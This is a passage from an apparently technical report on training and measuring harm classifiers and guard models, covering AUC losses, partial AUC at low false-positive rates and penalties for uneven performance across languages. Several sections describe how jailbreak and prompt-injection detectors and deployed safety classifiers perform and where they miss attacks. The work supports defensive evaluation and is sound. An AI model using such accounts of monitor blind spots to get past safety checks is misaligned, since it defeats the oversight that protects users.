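The share of positives in harm data depends on where the data come from. Unfiltered traffic is mostly harmless, and 8% of the comments that Borkan and colleagues released were toxic, which is close to the share of annoyed comments here. Developers of guard models often assemble much more balanced training sets, as the Qwen Team did in one of its experiments. The six sentence-pair tasks may be a better guide for these developers, and squared hinge made little difference on those tasks.

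### Why direct training can stall

A training step on pairs sums the updates from every pair in the batch, and these updates can cancel. Suppose a harmless message scores 0, harmful message A scores −3 and harmful message B scores −1. Raising one of the model's parameters would raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount and leave the harmless message's score unchanged. Both harmful messages wrongly score below the harmless one, so the update from A's pair raises the parameter and the update from B's pair lowers it.

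| Pairwise loss | Push up from A | Push down from B | Net push as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Logistic | 0.95 | 0.73 | 13% |
| Squared hinge | 8 | 4 | 33% |

The hinge loss does not change the parameter, although both pairs are wrong. Squared hinge moves it in the direction that corrects the worse mistake. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that when every pair in a batch falls short of the margin, the hinge update depends only on the difference between the two classes' average gradients. If those averages are nearly equal, the model hardly changes, however many pairs are wrong.

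This doesn't explain why the pairwise logistic loss does worse than the ordinary one, because the ordinary loss gives A and B the same weights, 0.95 and 0.73. Here Chen and colleagues point to the random variation between batches. When the average push is close to zero, this noise can still carry the model away from the place where it is stuck. With *B* positives and *B* negatives in a batch, the variance of the push in any one direction is

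$$\frac{V_1}{B} + \frac{V_2}{B^2}$$

$V_1$ is the variation within each class in the messages' average pushes, where each message's average is taken over all its possible partners. $V_2$ is the variation that remains between individual pairs. If all messages of the same class have the same average push, $V_1$ is zero and only the smaller term is left. With *B* = 16 and equal values of $V_1$ and $V_2$, removing the first term cuts the variance by a factor of 17. The ordinary logistic loss has one push per message, so the variance normally shrinks only in proportion to 1/*B*.

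A model that relies on noise to travel a fixed distance takes longer when there is less noise. The minimum expected number of steps is inversely proportional to the variance, so it grows with $B^2$ instead of *B*. In a simulation with *B* = 8, 76% of runs escaped within 180 steps under normal noise, compared with 3% under reduced noise.

Measurements on real models support part of this account. Chen and colleagues saved models at points where the average push against severe mistakes was strong and at others where it was weak. Doubling the batch size cut the noise variance by a factor of 2.0 to 2.1 at the strong points and 2.2 to 3.0 at the weak ones. If the first term had disappeared completely, the factor would have been 4, so the useful noise had shrunk but not vanished.

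Another experiment added noise to image models partway through training on the hinge loss. Noise along the direction that most quickly corrects severe mistakes clearly helped in 8 of 40 runs and clearly hurt in 19. Equally strong noise in random directions helped in one run and hurt in one. The direction of the noise evidently matters, but these results give little reason to think that more noise along the corrective direction would rescue a stalled model.

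### Why a warm-up helps

A warm-up on the ordinary logistic loss can remove many of the severe mistakes before pairwise training begins. Let $L_+$ be the average logistic loss on harmful messages, $L_-$ the average on harmless ones, and $\pi_M$ the share of pairs in which the harmful message scores at least *M* below the harmless one. Chen and colleagues prove that

$$\pi_M \le \frac{L_+ + L_-}{\log(1+e^{M/2})}$$

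If a harmful message scores at least 6 below a harmless one, then either the harmful message scores −3 or lower, or the harmless one scores 3 or higher. In either case, that message has a loss of at least 3.05, so the average losses of the two classes can't both be small if many pairs are misordered this badly. With an average loss of 0.2 in each class, at most 13% of pairs can be misordered by 6 or more.

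The bound is loose. A model that scores every message 0 makes no severe mistakes, but the bound would allow it to misorder 45% of pairs by 6. The bound shows that a successful warm-up limits severe mistakes, but not how long the warm-up needs to be.

Warm-ups helped most when direct training had gone badly. For Qwen on the WANLI contradiction task, a warm-up raised the score with hinge loss from 67.6 to 85.9. On the WANLI implication task, it raised the score with pairwise logistic loss from 71.1 to 83.9. Even so, pairwise logistic training with a warm-up scored lower than ordinary logistic training on seven of the eight text tasks.

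With squared hinge, a warm-up added only 0.2 points on average for Qwen and 0.9 for DistilBERT. Chen and colleagues argue that a good pretrained model starts with few severe mistakes and so needs a warm-up less. To test this, they compared pretrained and randomly initialised networks in 45 matched settings and found that warm-ups helped the pretrained ones less on average. A pretrained network can still need a warm-up, though. On iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of 8,142 species, they used a pretrained network with a new output layer. Its average AUC for telling each species from all the others was 97.7 with the ordinary logistic loss, 79.9 with squared hinge from the start and 98.1 with squared hinge after a warm-up.

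A developer who fine-tunes a guard from a strong language model could therefore probably start with squared hinge, but a warm-up is safer and takes little of the training, at most 10% for Qwen. Developers can also combine the losses throughout training. *AUC Maximization for Low-Resource Named Entity Recognition* (2022), which deals with finding names in text, describes earlier work that improved AUC by alternating between the logistic loss and an AUC loss.

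### Wrong labels

Squared hinge gives the most weight to the worst mistakes, which is a drawback if some of them are labelling errors. A symmetric loss is designed to cope with such errors. A pairwise loss is symmetric if $\varphi(d) + \varphi(-d)$ is the same constant for every score difference *d*. Suppose that a share *a* of the messages labelled harmful really are harmful, and that a share *b* of those labelled harmless are in fact harmful. If the mislabelled messages are otherwise typical of their true class, then for a symmetric loss

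$$\text{loss on noisy labels} = (a-b)\times\text{loss on correct labels} + \text{constant}$$

This is because a pair with both labels wrong contributes the constant minus the correct loss, while a pair whose messages really belong to the same class contributes half the constant on average. As long as *a* is larger than *b*, the same model minimises the noisy and correct losses. For example, with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.05, the noisy loss is 0.85 times the correct loss plus a constant.

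Harm labels probably don't meet the condition, because raters are more likely to mislabel borderline messages than typical ones. A symmetric loss also can't be convex unless it is a straight line. The sigmoid loss, $1/(1+e^d)$, is symmetric, but it gives a pair misordered by 3 points a weight of only 0.045, so, like normal smoothing, it does little to correct the model's worst mistakes.

*Benchmarking Deep AUROC Optimization* (Zhu, Wu and Yang, 2022) reports the largest set of experiments on the choice of AUC loss, comparing ten AUC losses in 14,400 training runs on 12 image and molecule datasets. The comparison didn't include the ordinary logistic loss, so the results can help a developer choose among AUC losses but not decide whether to use one.

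Zhu and colleagues conclude from results on the CheXpert X-rays that symmetric losses are better when labels are unreliable. The training labels came from software that read radiologists' reports. For consolidation, a lung condition with many uncertain labels, the barrier hinge loss, which is symmetric over a limited range of score differences, had the highest AUC at 0.888. But the ordinary hinge loss, which isn't symmetric, reached 0.887. Squared hinge had an AUC of 0.841.

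Whether a loss squares the shortfall from the margin fits these results better than whether it is symmetric. For consolidation, the four losses that square it had AUCs of 0.848 or lower, and the other six had 0.877 or higher. This suggests that it helps not to give large mistakes ever more weight, whether or not the loss is symmetric. The evidence is thin because the test set had 202 images, of which about 32 showed consolidation. A similar but smaller gap appeared for an enlarged heart, the condition with the fewest uncertain labels, so label noise may not be the cause.

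Cleaner labels may help more than a different loss. *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (2021) compared several ways of training a toxicity classifier on a mix of noisy and clean labels. The classifiers' AUCs differed significantly at first, but after a final round of training on clean labels alone, all were between 94.86% and 94.94%. The study didn't compare loss functions.

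### The missing test on harm classifiers

The main gap in the evidence is that none of these experiments trained a toxicity classifier or guard model on an AUC loss, and a published test of that kind is hard to find. *Investigating Bias In Automatic Toxic Comment Detection* (2021) follows the more usual practice of training a toxicity classifier on the logistic loss, then evaluating it by AUC, both overall and for comments that mention particular identities. *Adaptive Algorithms with Sharp Convergence Rates for Stochastic Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) trains a small language model to maximise AUC on an imbalanced set of tweets labelled by sentiment, but compares its method only with other ways of maximising AUC.

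Until someone runs such a test, the annoyance and fear tasks are the closest substitute. Like harm classification, they involve short online comments, a rare positive class and labels that depend on human judgement. Their results suggest that squared hinge gains up to two points, but little or nothing in some cases. The comments don't include instructions for violence or attempts to get round a chatbot's safeguards, and the experiments don't compare languages.

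A direct test would not need much compute. Chen and colleagues ran all their experiments in about 1,800 GPU-hours on four graphics cards with 24 GB of memory each, and the smaller HaloGuard has about half as many parameters as their Qwen model. A developer could fine-tune one guard on the same labelled messages separately with the ordinary logistic loss, a class-weighted version of it, and squared hinge after a warm-up, giving each the same amount of tuning. Including the weighted version would show whether any gain comes from comparing pairs or just from giving rare harmful messages more weight.

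## Whether the whole curve matters when few false alarms are allowed

The experiments compared losses by AUC, which may be the wrong measure for a filter on ordinary traffic. Nearly all messages are harmless, so an operator may have to set the threshold where it flags only one harmless message in a thousand. AUC still counts pairs with every harmless message, including the 99.9% that score below that threshold. The part of the ROC curve up to a false-positive rate of 0.1% is only 0.001 wide, so it can add at most 0.001 to AUC, even if the classifier catches every harmful message there.

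### Two classifiers with the same AUC

Suppose two classifiers both give harmless messages normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Harmful scores are also normal, with a standard deviation of 1 for the "narrow" classifier and 2 for the "wide" one. If the harmful scores have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right), \qquad \text{TPR at false-positive rate } u = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu - z_u}{\sigma}\right)$$

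where $z_u$ is the score that a share *u* of harmless messages exceed. Both classifiers have an AUC of 0.95 if $\mu$ is 2.33 for the narrow one and 3.68 for the wide one. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, $z_u$ is 3.09.

| False-positive rate | Harm caught, narrow | Harm caught, wide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 22% | 62% |
| 1% | 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 20% | 93% | 92% |
| 50% | 99% | 97% |

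The curves cross at a false-positive rate of about 16%. Below that rate, the wide classifier has a large advantage, which exactly offsets its small deficit over the much longer range above it, where no filter would run.

In a million messages of which 1,000 are harmful, each classifier flags 999 harmless messages at the 0.1% limit. The narrow one catches 222 of the harmful messages and the wide one catches 616, so about 18% of the narrow classifier's flags are correct, compared with 38% of the wide one's.

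Those percentages also depend on how common harm is. If 100,000 of the million messages were harmful, 99% of the wide classifier's flags would be correct at the same threshold, but its AUC would still be 0.95. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) makes the same point about tools that predict violence. For a tool with an AUC of about 0.70, roughly 70% of "high-risk" flags are correct when half the people assessed go on to be violent, but only about 10% are correct when 3% do.

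### Real detectors at low false-positive rates

Security researchers made a similar case against AUC for membership inference, where an attacker tries to determine whether a record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) recommends reporting the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate such as 0.1% or 0.001%, along with an ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which stretch the part of the curve where false-positive rates are low.

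Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) did this in *PromptShield* for detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will process. The table shows two existing detectors and three that they fine-tuned.

| Detector | AUC | Caught at 1% | At 0.5% | At 0.1% | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
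| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| PromptShield, FLAN-T5-base | 0.971 | 70.7% | 62.9% | 34.7% | 20.8% |
| PromptShield, FLAN-T5-large | 0.985 | 55.6% | 46.3% | 40.6% | 35.7% |
| PromptShield, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |

Jacob and colleagues conclude that AUC predicts performance poorly at low false-positive rates, and cite InjecGuard's lead over PromptGuard as evidence. But InjecGuard is ahead at 1% and 0.5%, behind at 0.1% and ahead again at 0.05%. Some of this variation may be chance, because the test set has about 24,000 prompts and 0.05% of them is only 12.

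Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found larger gaps among detectors that look for jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a chatbot's safeguards) in the chatbot's internal activity. They tested four such detectors on four language models and 12 families of attack. The detector with the highest average AUC, 0.962, caught 17.4% of attacks on average when they set the threshold for a false-positive rate of 1%. No detector averaged more than 41.6% at that rate.

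The mismatch can be extreme, as it was for one attack family on Llama 2. A detector called MTK had an AUC of 0.942 for this family but caught only 11% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4%. At 7.6%, it caught all of them. If the scores of attacks and harmless prompts had been normally distributed with equal spreads, a detector with the same AUC would have caught about 73% at the lower rate. The attacks must have had almost identical scores. If every attack scored the same and 5.8% of harmless prompts scored higher, AUC would be exactly 0.942, and the detector would catch nothing until the false-positive rate reached 5.8%.

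### Where deployed classifiers run

Anthropic has published figures from real traffic for classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported that an early version, aimed at chemical weapons, raised refusals on its Claude.ai service by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage successor. The first stage is a low-compute probe, a small classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activity. It screens every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a larger model. Cunningham and colleagues ran the two-stage system in the background on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

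Google's figures come from test sets. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their work informed the probes that Google deployed, but the paper doesn't give a false-positive rate for those.

| Classifier | Messages | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2026, final decision | Production traffic | 0.05% |
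| Anthropic 2026, first stage | Production traffic | 5.5% |
| Google, selected probe | Ordinary coding prompts | 0.7% |
| Google, selected probe | Very long coding prompts | 1.2% |
| Google, selected probe | Harmless cybersecurity questions | 6.7% |
| Google, selected probe | Harmless cybersecurity conversations | 11.5% |

Anthropic's 0.05% is the share of all queries that the system would have refused, although Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries. The difference hardly matters when almost all traffic is harmless, because the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05%. The first stage can flag about a hundred times as many queries because users never see its mistakes.

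Google's rates depend heavily on which harmless messages the test includes. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold by minimising a weighted error, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. Accepting more false alarms therefore lowers the error only if detection rises by more than ten percentage points for each extra point of false alarms. With these weights, the narrow classifier would have a false-positive rate of 1.6% and the wide one 0.6%. The weighted error also distinguishes the two classifiers, at 5.3% for the narrow one and 3.1% for the wide one, while AUC does not.

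### Partial AUC

Partial AUC measures the area under only the left-hand part of the ROC curve, up to a chosen false-positive rate $\beta$. Dividing by $\beta$ puts it on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\text{pAUC}_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\int_0^\beta \text{TPR}(u)\,du$$

Partial AUC is the chance that a random harmful message scores higher than a random message from the highest-scoring share $\beta$ of harmless messages. In the earlier example of seven messages, the highest-scoring quarter of the harmless ones is the single message at 0.7. One of the three harmful messages scores higher than that, so partial AUC is 1/3, compared with a full AUC of 0.83. With $\beta$ at 0.1%, the narrow classifier has a partial AUC of about 0.16 and the wide one about 0.56.

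Two-way partial AUC also sets a minimum true-positive rate, $\alpha$. It ignores the harmful messages that are easiest to catch and compares the rest with the highest-scoring harmless ones. If we drop the harmful message scored 0.9 and keep the harmless ones scored 0.7 and 0.3, two of the four remaining pairs are in the right order, which gives 0.5. *Optimizing Two-way Partial AUC with an End-to-end Framework* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that this measure is inconsistent with the one-way version, so improving one doesn't necessarily improve the other.

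Two-way partial AUC is less useful under a strict false-positive limit. If a developer requires a true-positive rate of at least 70% at a false-positive rate of at most 0.1%, the narrow and wide classifiers both score zero, because neither curve enters that region.

### Training on the highest-scoring harmless messages

Because the true probability of harm ranks messages best at every false-positive rate, training for partial AUC can help only when the model falls short of that ideal. The simplest objective keeps a pairwise loss $\varphi$ but restricts it to the harmless messages with the highest scores:

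$$\frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+}\ \frac{1}{\beta n_-}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{top }\beta}\varphi\big(s_i^+ - s_j^-\big)$$

With a million harmless messages and $\beta$ at 0.1%, each harmful message forms pairs with only 1,000 of them.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *When AUC meets DRO*, show that this is a case of distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to do well under the least favourable reweighting of its data. For each harmful message, imagine an adversary who distributes a total weight of 1 over the harmless messages to make the loss as large as possible:

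$$\max_{p}\ \sum_{j} p_j\,\varphi\big(s_i^+ - s_j^-\big) \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_j p_j = 1,\quad 0 \le p_j \le \frac{1}{\beta n_-}$$

The loss is larger for higher-scoring harmless messages, so the adversary gives them as much weight as the cap allows. With four harmless messages and $\beta = 1/2$, the cap is 1/2, so the two highest-scoring messages get weight 1/2 each and the others get none. With $\beta = 1$, the cap is 1/4, so all four get equal weight and the objective is the same as in ordinary AUC training.

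A softer version replaces the cap with a penalty for uneven weights, which makes each weight proportional to $e^{\varphi/\lambda}$. For the harmful message at 0.6, with the squared hinge loss, the harmless message at 0.7 gets 44% of the weight when $\lambda$ is 1 and 95% when $\lambda$ is 0.2. *DACTYL* (2025) uses such weights to train text classifiers for two-way partial AUC.

Older methods for linear models had a similar aim. Yang and Ying describe the p-norm push, which counts how many harmful messages each harmless one outranks, raises each count to a power, and adds up the results, so the largest counts dominate the sum. The infinite push uses only the largest count. A later method, TopPush, compares each harmful message with just the highest-scoring harmless one, so the computation per step grows with the number of messages instead of the number of pairs.

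The difficulty in training a neural network is that a small batch rarely contains any of the highest-scoring 0.1% of harmless messages. A batch with 16 harmless messages has a 98% chance of containing none. A developer could use the highest-scoring harmless message in each batch instead, but on average about 6% of all harmless messages score higher than the top one of 16, so this would train the model for a false-positive rate nearer 6% than 0.1%.

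Zhu and colleagues avoid this bias by learning a cut-off for each harmful message and counting only pairs whose loss exceeds it. They multiply the losses of those pairs by $1/\beta$ to compensate for the dropped pairs. At $\beta = 0.1\%$, roughly one pair in a thousand would count, with a thousand times the weight, which makes the gradient very noisy. Their bound on the number of training steps is also proportional to $1/\beta$, so it is 300 times larger at 0.1% than at 30%.

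Their experiments used much looser limits. The table gives partial AUC on test images for false-positive rates up to 30%. Every method began with a round of training on the logistic loss.

| Dataset | Logistic loss | Squared hinge on all pairs | Squared hinge on top negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.845 | 0.866 | 0.877 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.734 | 0.747 | 0.755 |
| Melanoma | 0.765 | 0.782 | 0.809 |

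Ordinary AUC training achieved between two fifths and two thirds of the improvement. This is encouraging for AUC training at a false-alarm rate of 30%, but it is little evidence of how well it would work at 0.1%.

Wrong labels also cause problems at strict limits, because harmful messages labelled harmless tend to score high. Suppose the wide classifier scores a million messages labelled harmless, of which 1,000 are really harmful. The 1,000 highest-scoring messages would include about 570 of the mislabelled ones. Training the model to rank harmful messages above those 1,000 top scorers would mostly teach it to give harmful messages lower scores.

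Anthropic's probe was trained with another method that concentrates on confident false alarms. The probe scores an exchange after every token, and one high score is enough to block the rest of the reply. Cunningham and colleagues kept the logistic loss but weighted each token by $e^{z/\tau}$, where *z* is the probe's smoothed score and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights differ. The weights have the same exponential form as those in the softer version of partial AUC training, but they apply to tokens within one exchange, not to messages across the dataset. With thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the weighting reduced the share of successful attacks, and combining it with smoothing worked best. This is direct evidence from a harm classifier that changing the loss, without training on pairs, can help at a low false-positive rate.

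### The defence of the full AUC

AUC is much easier to estimate than the detection rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate. If a developer sets the threshold using 10,000 harmless messages, only ten lie above it, and the true false-positive rate could be from about 0.05% to 0.17%. Across that range, the narrow classifier would catch between 16% and 27% of harm. With 1,000 harmful messages added, the same data would be enough to estimate its AUC to within 0.01. The same problem arises even in production tests. Anthropic measured the 0.38-point rise in refusals on 5,000 conversations, where it amounts to 19 extra refusals and was not statistically significant.

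Tehabsim and colleagues provide an example of this stability, although they argue against relying on AUC. They repeatedly redrew the reference prompts that MTK uses to compute its scores. On Mistral, detection of one attack family ranged from 0% to 100% at a 5% false-positive limit, while average AUC over all families changed relatively little. A developer who compared versions by their detection rates on a single draw could easily pick the wrong one. But these swings also affect users, and a developer who looked only at average AUC would miss them.

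Another advantage of AUC is that the developer doesn't need to know the threshold in advance. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, a meeting on openness and AI safety, lists AUC among the metrics for comparing safety classifiers and suggests adjusting the threshold to limit over-filtering. The same model might serve as a first stage at a 5% false-positive rate for one customer and make final decisions at 0.1% for another. The false-positive rate at a fixed threshold can also change with the data. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold for a 5% rate on curated prompts, MTK flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real users. A model trained for one narrow part of the curve could therefore end up operating on another.

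The choice of measure doesn't change which classifier ranks higher when one is better at every false-positive rate. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) compares an off-the-shelf guard with two fine-tuned versions at false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%. Both versions caught more harm than the off-the-shelf guard at every rate tested, so they would also have a higher partial AUC over any part of that range. A developer can plot the curves to check whether they cross before choosing which area to use.

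AUC is most useful for ordering a queue that people will read to the end. One minus AUC is the average share of harmless messages that come before a harmful one. In a queue of 1,000 user reports, 300 of them harmful, an AUC of 0.95 means a moderator reads an average of 35 harmless reports before reaching a given harmful one. The average is the same for the narrow and the wide classifier.

Many queues are too long for reviewers to read in full. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) ranks 4,054 alarms from safety monitors to help reviewers find the 638 that were false. It reports AUC and the number of false alarms reviewers would find by reading the top 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% or 20% of the queue. At 5%, reviewers would read about 200 alarms, and the order of the other 3,850 would not affect what they find.

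## The case for penalising variation in AUC between groups

A classifier can have a high AUC, or catch most harm at a strict false-positive limit, and still rank messages poorly in some of the languages it serves. Meisner and colleagues address this by adding a penalty for variance in AUC between groups to the training objective. In their tests on kidney patients and simulated hospitals, the penalty often narrowed the spread with little loss in average AUC. Published tests on harm classifiers are again hard to find. The method also has a flaw. When the penalty is weighted heavily, the objective rewards a worse ranking in the best-served group.

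### The penalised objective

Let $A_c$ be the AUC within stratum *c*, $w_c$ the stratum's share of all positives, and $\bar A$ the adjusted AUC. Meisner and colleagues choose the model that maximises

$$\bar A-\lambda\sum_c w_c\,(A_c-\bar A)^2,\qquad \bar A=\sum_c w_c A_c$$

$\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. When it is zero, only the adjusted AUC remains, as in their simulations with outliers. During training they replace each $A_c$ with its smoothed version so that gradient methods can maximise the whole expression.

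Weighting by positives makes hospitals with many cases count more, where AUC estimates tend to be more precise, as Meisner and colleagues explain in an earlier version of the paper. In a harm classifier, the same choice would give little protection to languages with few examples. In data shaped like UbuntuGuard, a poor AUC in Nyanja (39 items) would count about an eleventh as much as an equally poor one in Swahili (435 items). A developer could weight languages equally instead, but the estimates would be noisier.

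The penalty aims to make performance predictable in places the study didn't cover. Meisner and colleagues compare two hypothetical combinations of markers. One has an adjusted AUC of 0.70, with AUCs at individual hospitals ranging from 0.55 to 0.85. The other has an adjusted AUC of 0.68, with a range of 0.64 to 0.72. They suggest the second may be the better choice, since its AUC in a new hospital could fall within a narrower range.

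They give only the ranges, so suppose that there are five hospitals with equal weights and evenly spaced AUCs.

| Combination | AUCs in the five hospitals | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.55, 0.625, 0.70, 0.775, 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.01125 |
| Second | 0.64, 0.66, 0.68, 0.70, 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.0008 |

The second scores higher when $0.68-0.0008\lambda > 0.70-0.01125\lambda$, which is true when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.02/0.01045, or about 1.9. Useful values of $\lambda$ can be much larger than 1 because variances of AUCs are small. For instance, a standard deviation of 0.04 is a variance of only 0.0016.

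### Training on pairs from the same group

Both parts of the objective ignore pairs of patients from different hospitals. Meisner, Parikh and Kerr (2017), in *Biomarker Combinations for Diagnosis and Prognosis in Multicenter Studies*, explain why. Knowing a patient's hospital can help predict disease, but a test that used the hospital as an input wouldn't work at other hospitals. Even if the hospital is left out, markers that differ between hospitals can stand in for it. Comparing patients only within a hospital removes the influence of anything that is constant there.

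Harm data have the same problem. If a developer takes Spanish messages from user reports and English ones from ordinary traffic, training on all pairs rewards higher scores for Spanish words, while training only on pairs of messages in the same language doesn't.

Logistic regression can also work within groups. Meisner and colleagues recommend giving each hospital its own constant term, and one way to fit such a model, conditional logistic regression, takes the number of sick patients in each hospital as given. For a hospital with one sick and one healthy patient, the loss is

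$$-\log\frac{e^{s_+}}{e^{s_+}+e^{s_-}}=\log\big(1+e^{-(s_+-s_-)}\big)$$

This is exactly the pairwise logistic loss. A hospital where everyone is sick, or everyone healthy, contributes nothing to either method.

The largest test of same-group pairs comes from product recommendation. In *Enhancing Personalized Ranking With Differentiable Group AUC Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models for the Chinese delivery company Meituan on 2.8 billion records from 267 million users. Each user is a group, and a positive is an item the user clicked. The training loss combines the ordinary logistic loss with an exponential loss on each user's hardest pair in a batch, meaning the lowest-scoring positive and the highest-scoring negative. The table gives results for one of the models as percentages. Group AUC is the average of individual users' AUCs.

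| Training loss | AUC | Group AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic only | 75.89 | 68.19 |
| Plus all pairs in the batch | 75.90 | 68.21 |
| Plus the hardest pair in the batch | 76.03 | 68.35 |
| Plus the hardest pair for each user | 76.11 | 68.62 |

Results varied by about 0.02 points between runs, so the gain from matching pairs by user is small but real. In a week-long live test, the new loss raised clicks by 1.40% and orders by 0.65%.

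Sun and colleagues sorted the data by user so that each user's positives and negatives landed in the same batch. A guard developer could sort by language in the same way. Keeping the logistic loss also sets the level of the scores in each language, which training on same-language pairs alone would leave undetermined. However, Sun and colleagues' loss has no variance penalty, and a harm classifier needs comparable scores between languages more than a recommender needs them between users.

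### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Ordinary cross-validation holds out random patients, which tests a combination on new patients at familiar hospitals. To find out about new hospitals, Meisner and colleagues hold out a whole hospital at a time:

1. Pick a range of values for $\lambda$.
2. For each value, fit the combination on all hospitals except one and compute its AUC in the hospital left out. Repeat until every hospital has had its turn.
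3. Plot the held-out AUCs, their weighted average and their spread against $\lambda$.
4. Choose $\lambda$ by looking at the plot, then refit on all the hospitals.

They leave the last step to judgement because the acceptable loss in average AUC depends on the use. A developer who wants a rule might use the tuning scheme that *Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) derives from theory for a similar penalty on the variance of losses.

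The kidney data come from six hospitals with 53 to 483 patients each. At the weakest penalty Meisner and colleagues tried, $\lambda = 0.1$, the held-out AUCs ranged from 0.604 to 0.725. At $\lambda = 10^{1.5}$, or about 31.6, the lowest AUC rose to 0.627 and the highest fell to 0.699, with essentially no loss on average. Meisner and colleagues expect the penalty to reduce variation between hospitals by 25% to 30%.

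That estimate is probably a little optimistic, because they picked $\lambda$ after seeing the same held-out AUCs. Some of the original spread may also be due to chance. Kidney injury rates ranged from 7.8% to 22.9% across hospitals, so the smallest hospital had between 4 and 12 cases.

The penalty changed the weights on the three markers, which Meisner and colleagues list in full:

| Training objective | NGAL (urine) | h-FABP (blood) | Troponin I (blood) |
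|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic likelihood | 0.072 | 0.992 | −0.107 |
| Adjusted AUC | 0.011 | 0.959 | −0.285 |
| Adjusted AUC with penalty | −0.107 | 0.991 | 0.080 |

All three combinations rely mostly on h-FABP, and the penalty mainly removed the negative weight on troponin. A guard with billions of parameters has many more ways, including bad ones, to even out its performance than a model with three weights.

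### Simulated hospitals where the penalty failed

Meisner and colleagues also tried the penalty on nearly 400 simulated datasets. Each had 200 patients from each of six training hospitals, with 44 other hospitals for testing. In many of the 19 datasets that they plot, variation in AUC between test hospitals fell with little loss in average AUC, and in one the average rose slightly. In others, it was unclear from the held-out AUCs which $\lambda$ to choose, or the average fell faster than expected from those AUCs.

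In a small number of datasets, variation in AUC between the test hospitals grew with $\lambda$, although it fell in the training data and the held-out hospitals. A developer relying on those results could choose a penalty that lowered the average AUC in the test hospitals and increased its variation. Neither effect was large in the example that Meisner and colleagues plot. They attribute such failures to training hospitals that don't represent the rest.

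The set-up of that example suggests another reason. The same combination of markers was best in every hospital, and AUCs differed mainly because the markers varied more among patients at some hospitals than at others. Any other combination would have had a lower AUC everywhere, so the penalty could only make the ranking worse. In the two successes that Meisner and colleagues feature most prominently, the link between markers and disease differed by hospital, so a compromise could help some hospitals at the expense of others.

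With plenty of data, a very flexible harm classifier would almost learn the true probability of harm, which gives the best ranking within every language. Penalising variation in AUC could then make the classifier much more even only by making its ranking worse in some languages. The penalty can help more with a small classifier that must trade ranking quality in one language against ranking quality in another.

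### Leaving out one language

With 17 languages and ten values of $\lambda$, leaving out one language at a time would take 170 fine-tuning runs, plus a final one on all the data. The kidney analysis needed more fits, but each fit estimated only three weights. A developer could save time by leaving out one group of related languages at a time. With the eight clusters that Bansal and Mishra used for CREST and five values of $\lambda$, this would take 40 runs, plus the final one.

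Leaving out a whole cluster of related languages is also a more demanding test than leaving out a single language. Hindi training data worked almost as well for Assamese as Assamese data did, so leaving out Assamese but keeping Hindi would reveal little about how a classifier performs on a language with no close relative in the data.

If the data are translations of one set of messages, the developer also has to keep the 16 other versions of each message tested in the left-out language out of the training data, or the test will partly measure memorisation. Even then, the base model was probably trained on ordinary text in the left-out language, so the test measures how the guard performs in a language for which it had no harm labels, which is easier than a language that is entirely new to it.

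Meisner and colleagues prove that, for a fixed $\lambda$, their method approaches the best achievable value of the penalised objective as the numbers of hospitals and patients grow. They assume that the hospitals are a random sample, and they offer no guarantee for any particular new one. The theory fits languages less well than hospitals. Languages with labelled harm data are far from a random sample, since developers collect labels where users and annotators are plentiful. If a guard will serve only the languages in its training data, the developer can skip this procedure and choose $\lambda$ on held-out messages in each language.

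### How the penalty can push a group down

The gradient of the objective shows what the penalty does to each stratum. Meisner and colleagues don't give this result, but it follows from their formula. Differentiating with respect to one stratum's AUC gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial A_c}\Big[\bar A-\lambda\sum_k w_k(A_k-\bar A)^2\Big]=w_c\,\big[1-2\lambda(A_c-\bar A)\big]$$

Changing $A_c$ also moves the average, but this does not affect the penalty's derivative because the weighted deviations from the average sum to zero. Without a penalty, each stratum's weight is its share of the positives. The penalty multiplies that share by the expression in square brackets, which is above 1 for strata below the average and below 1 for those above it.

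The multiplier turns negative when a stratum's AUC is more than $1/(2\lambda)$ above the average. At $\lambda=31.6$, this limit is only 0.016. Beyond it, lowering the stratum's AUC raises the objective, so training pushes down the AUC of the best-served stratum.

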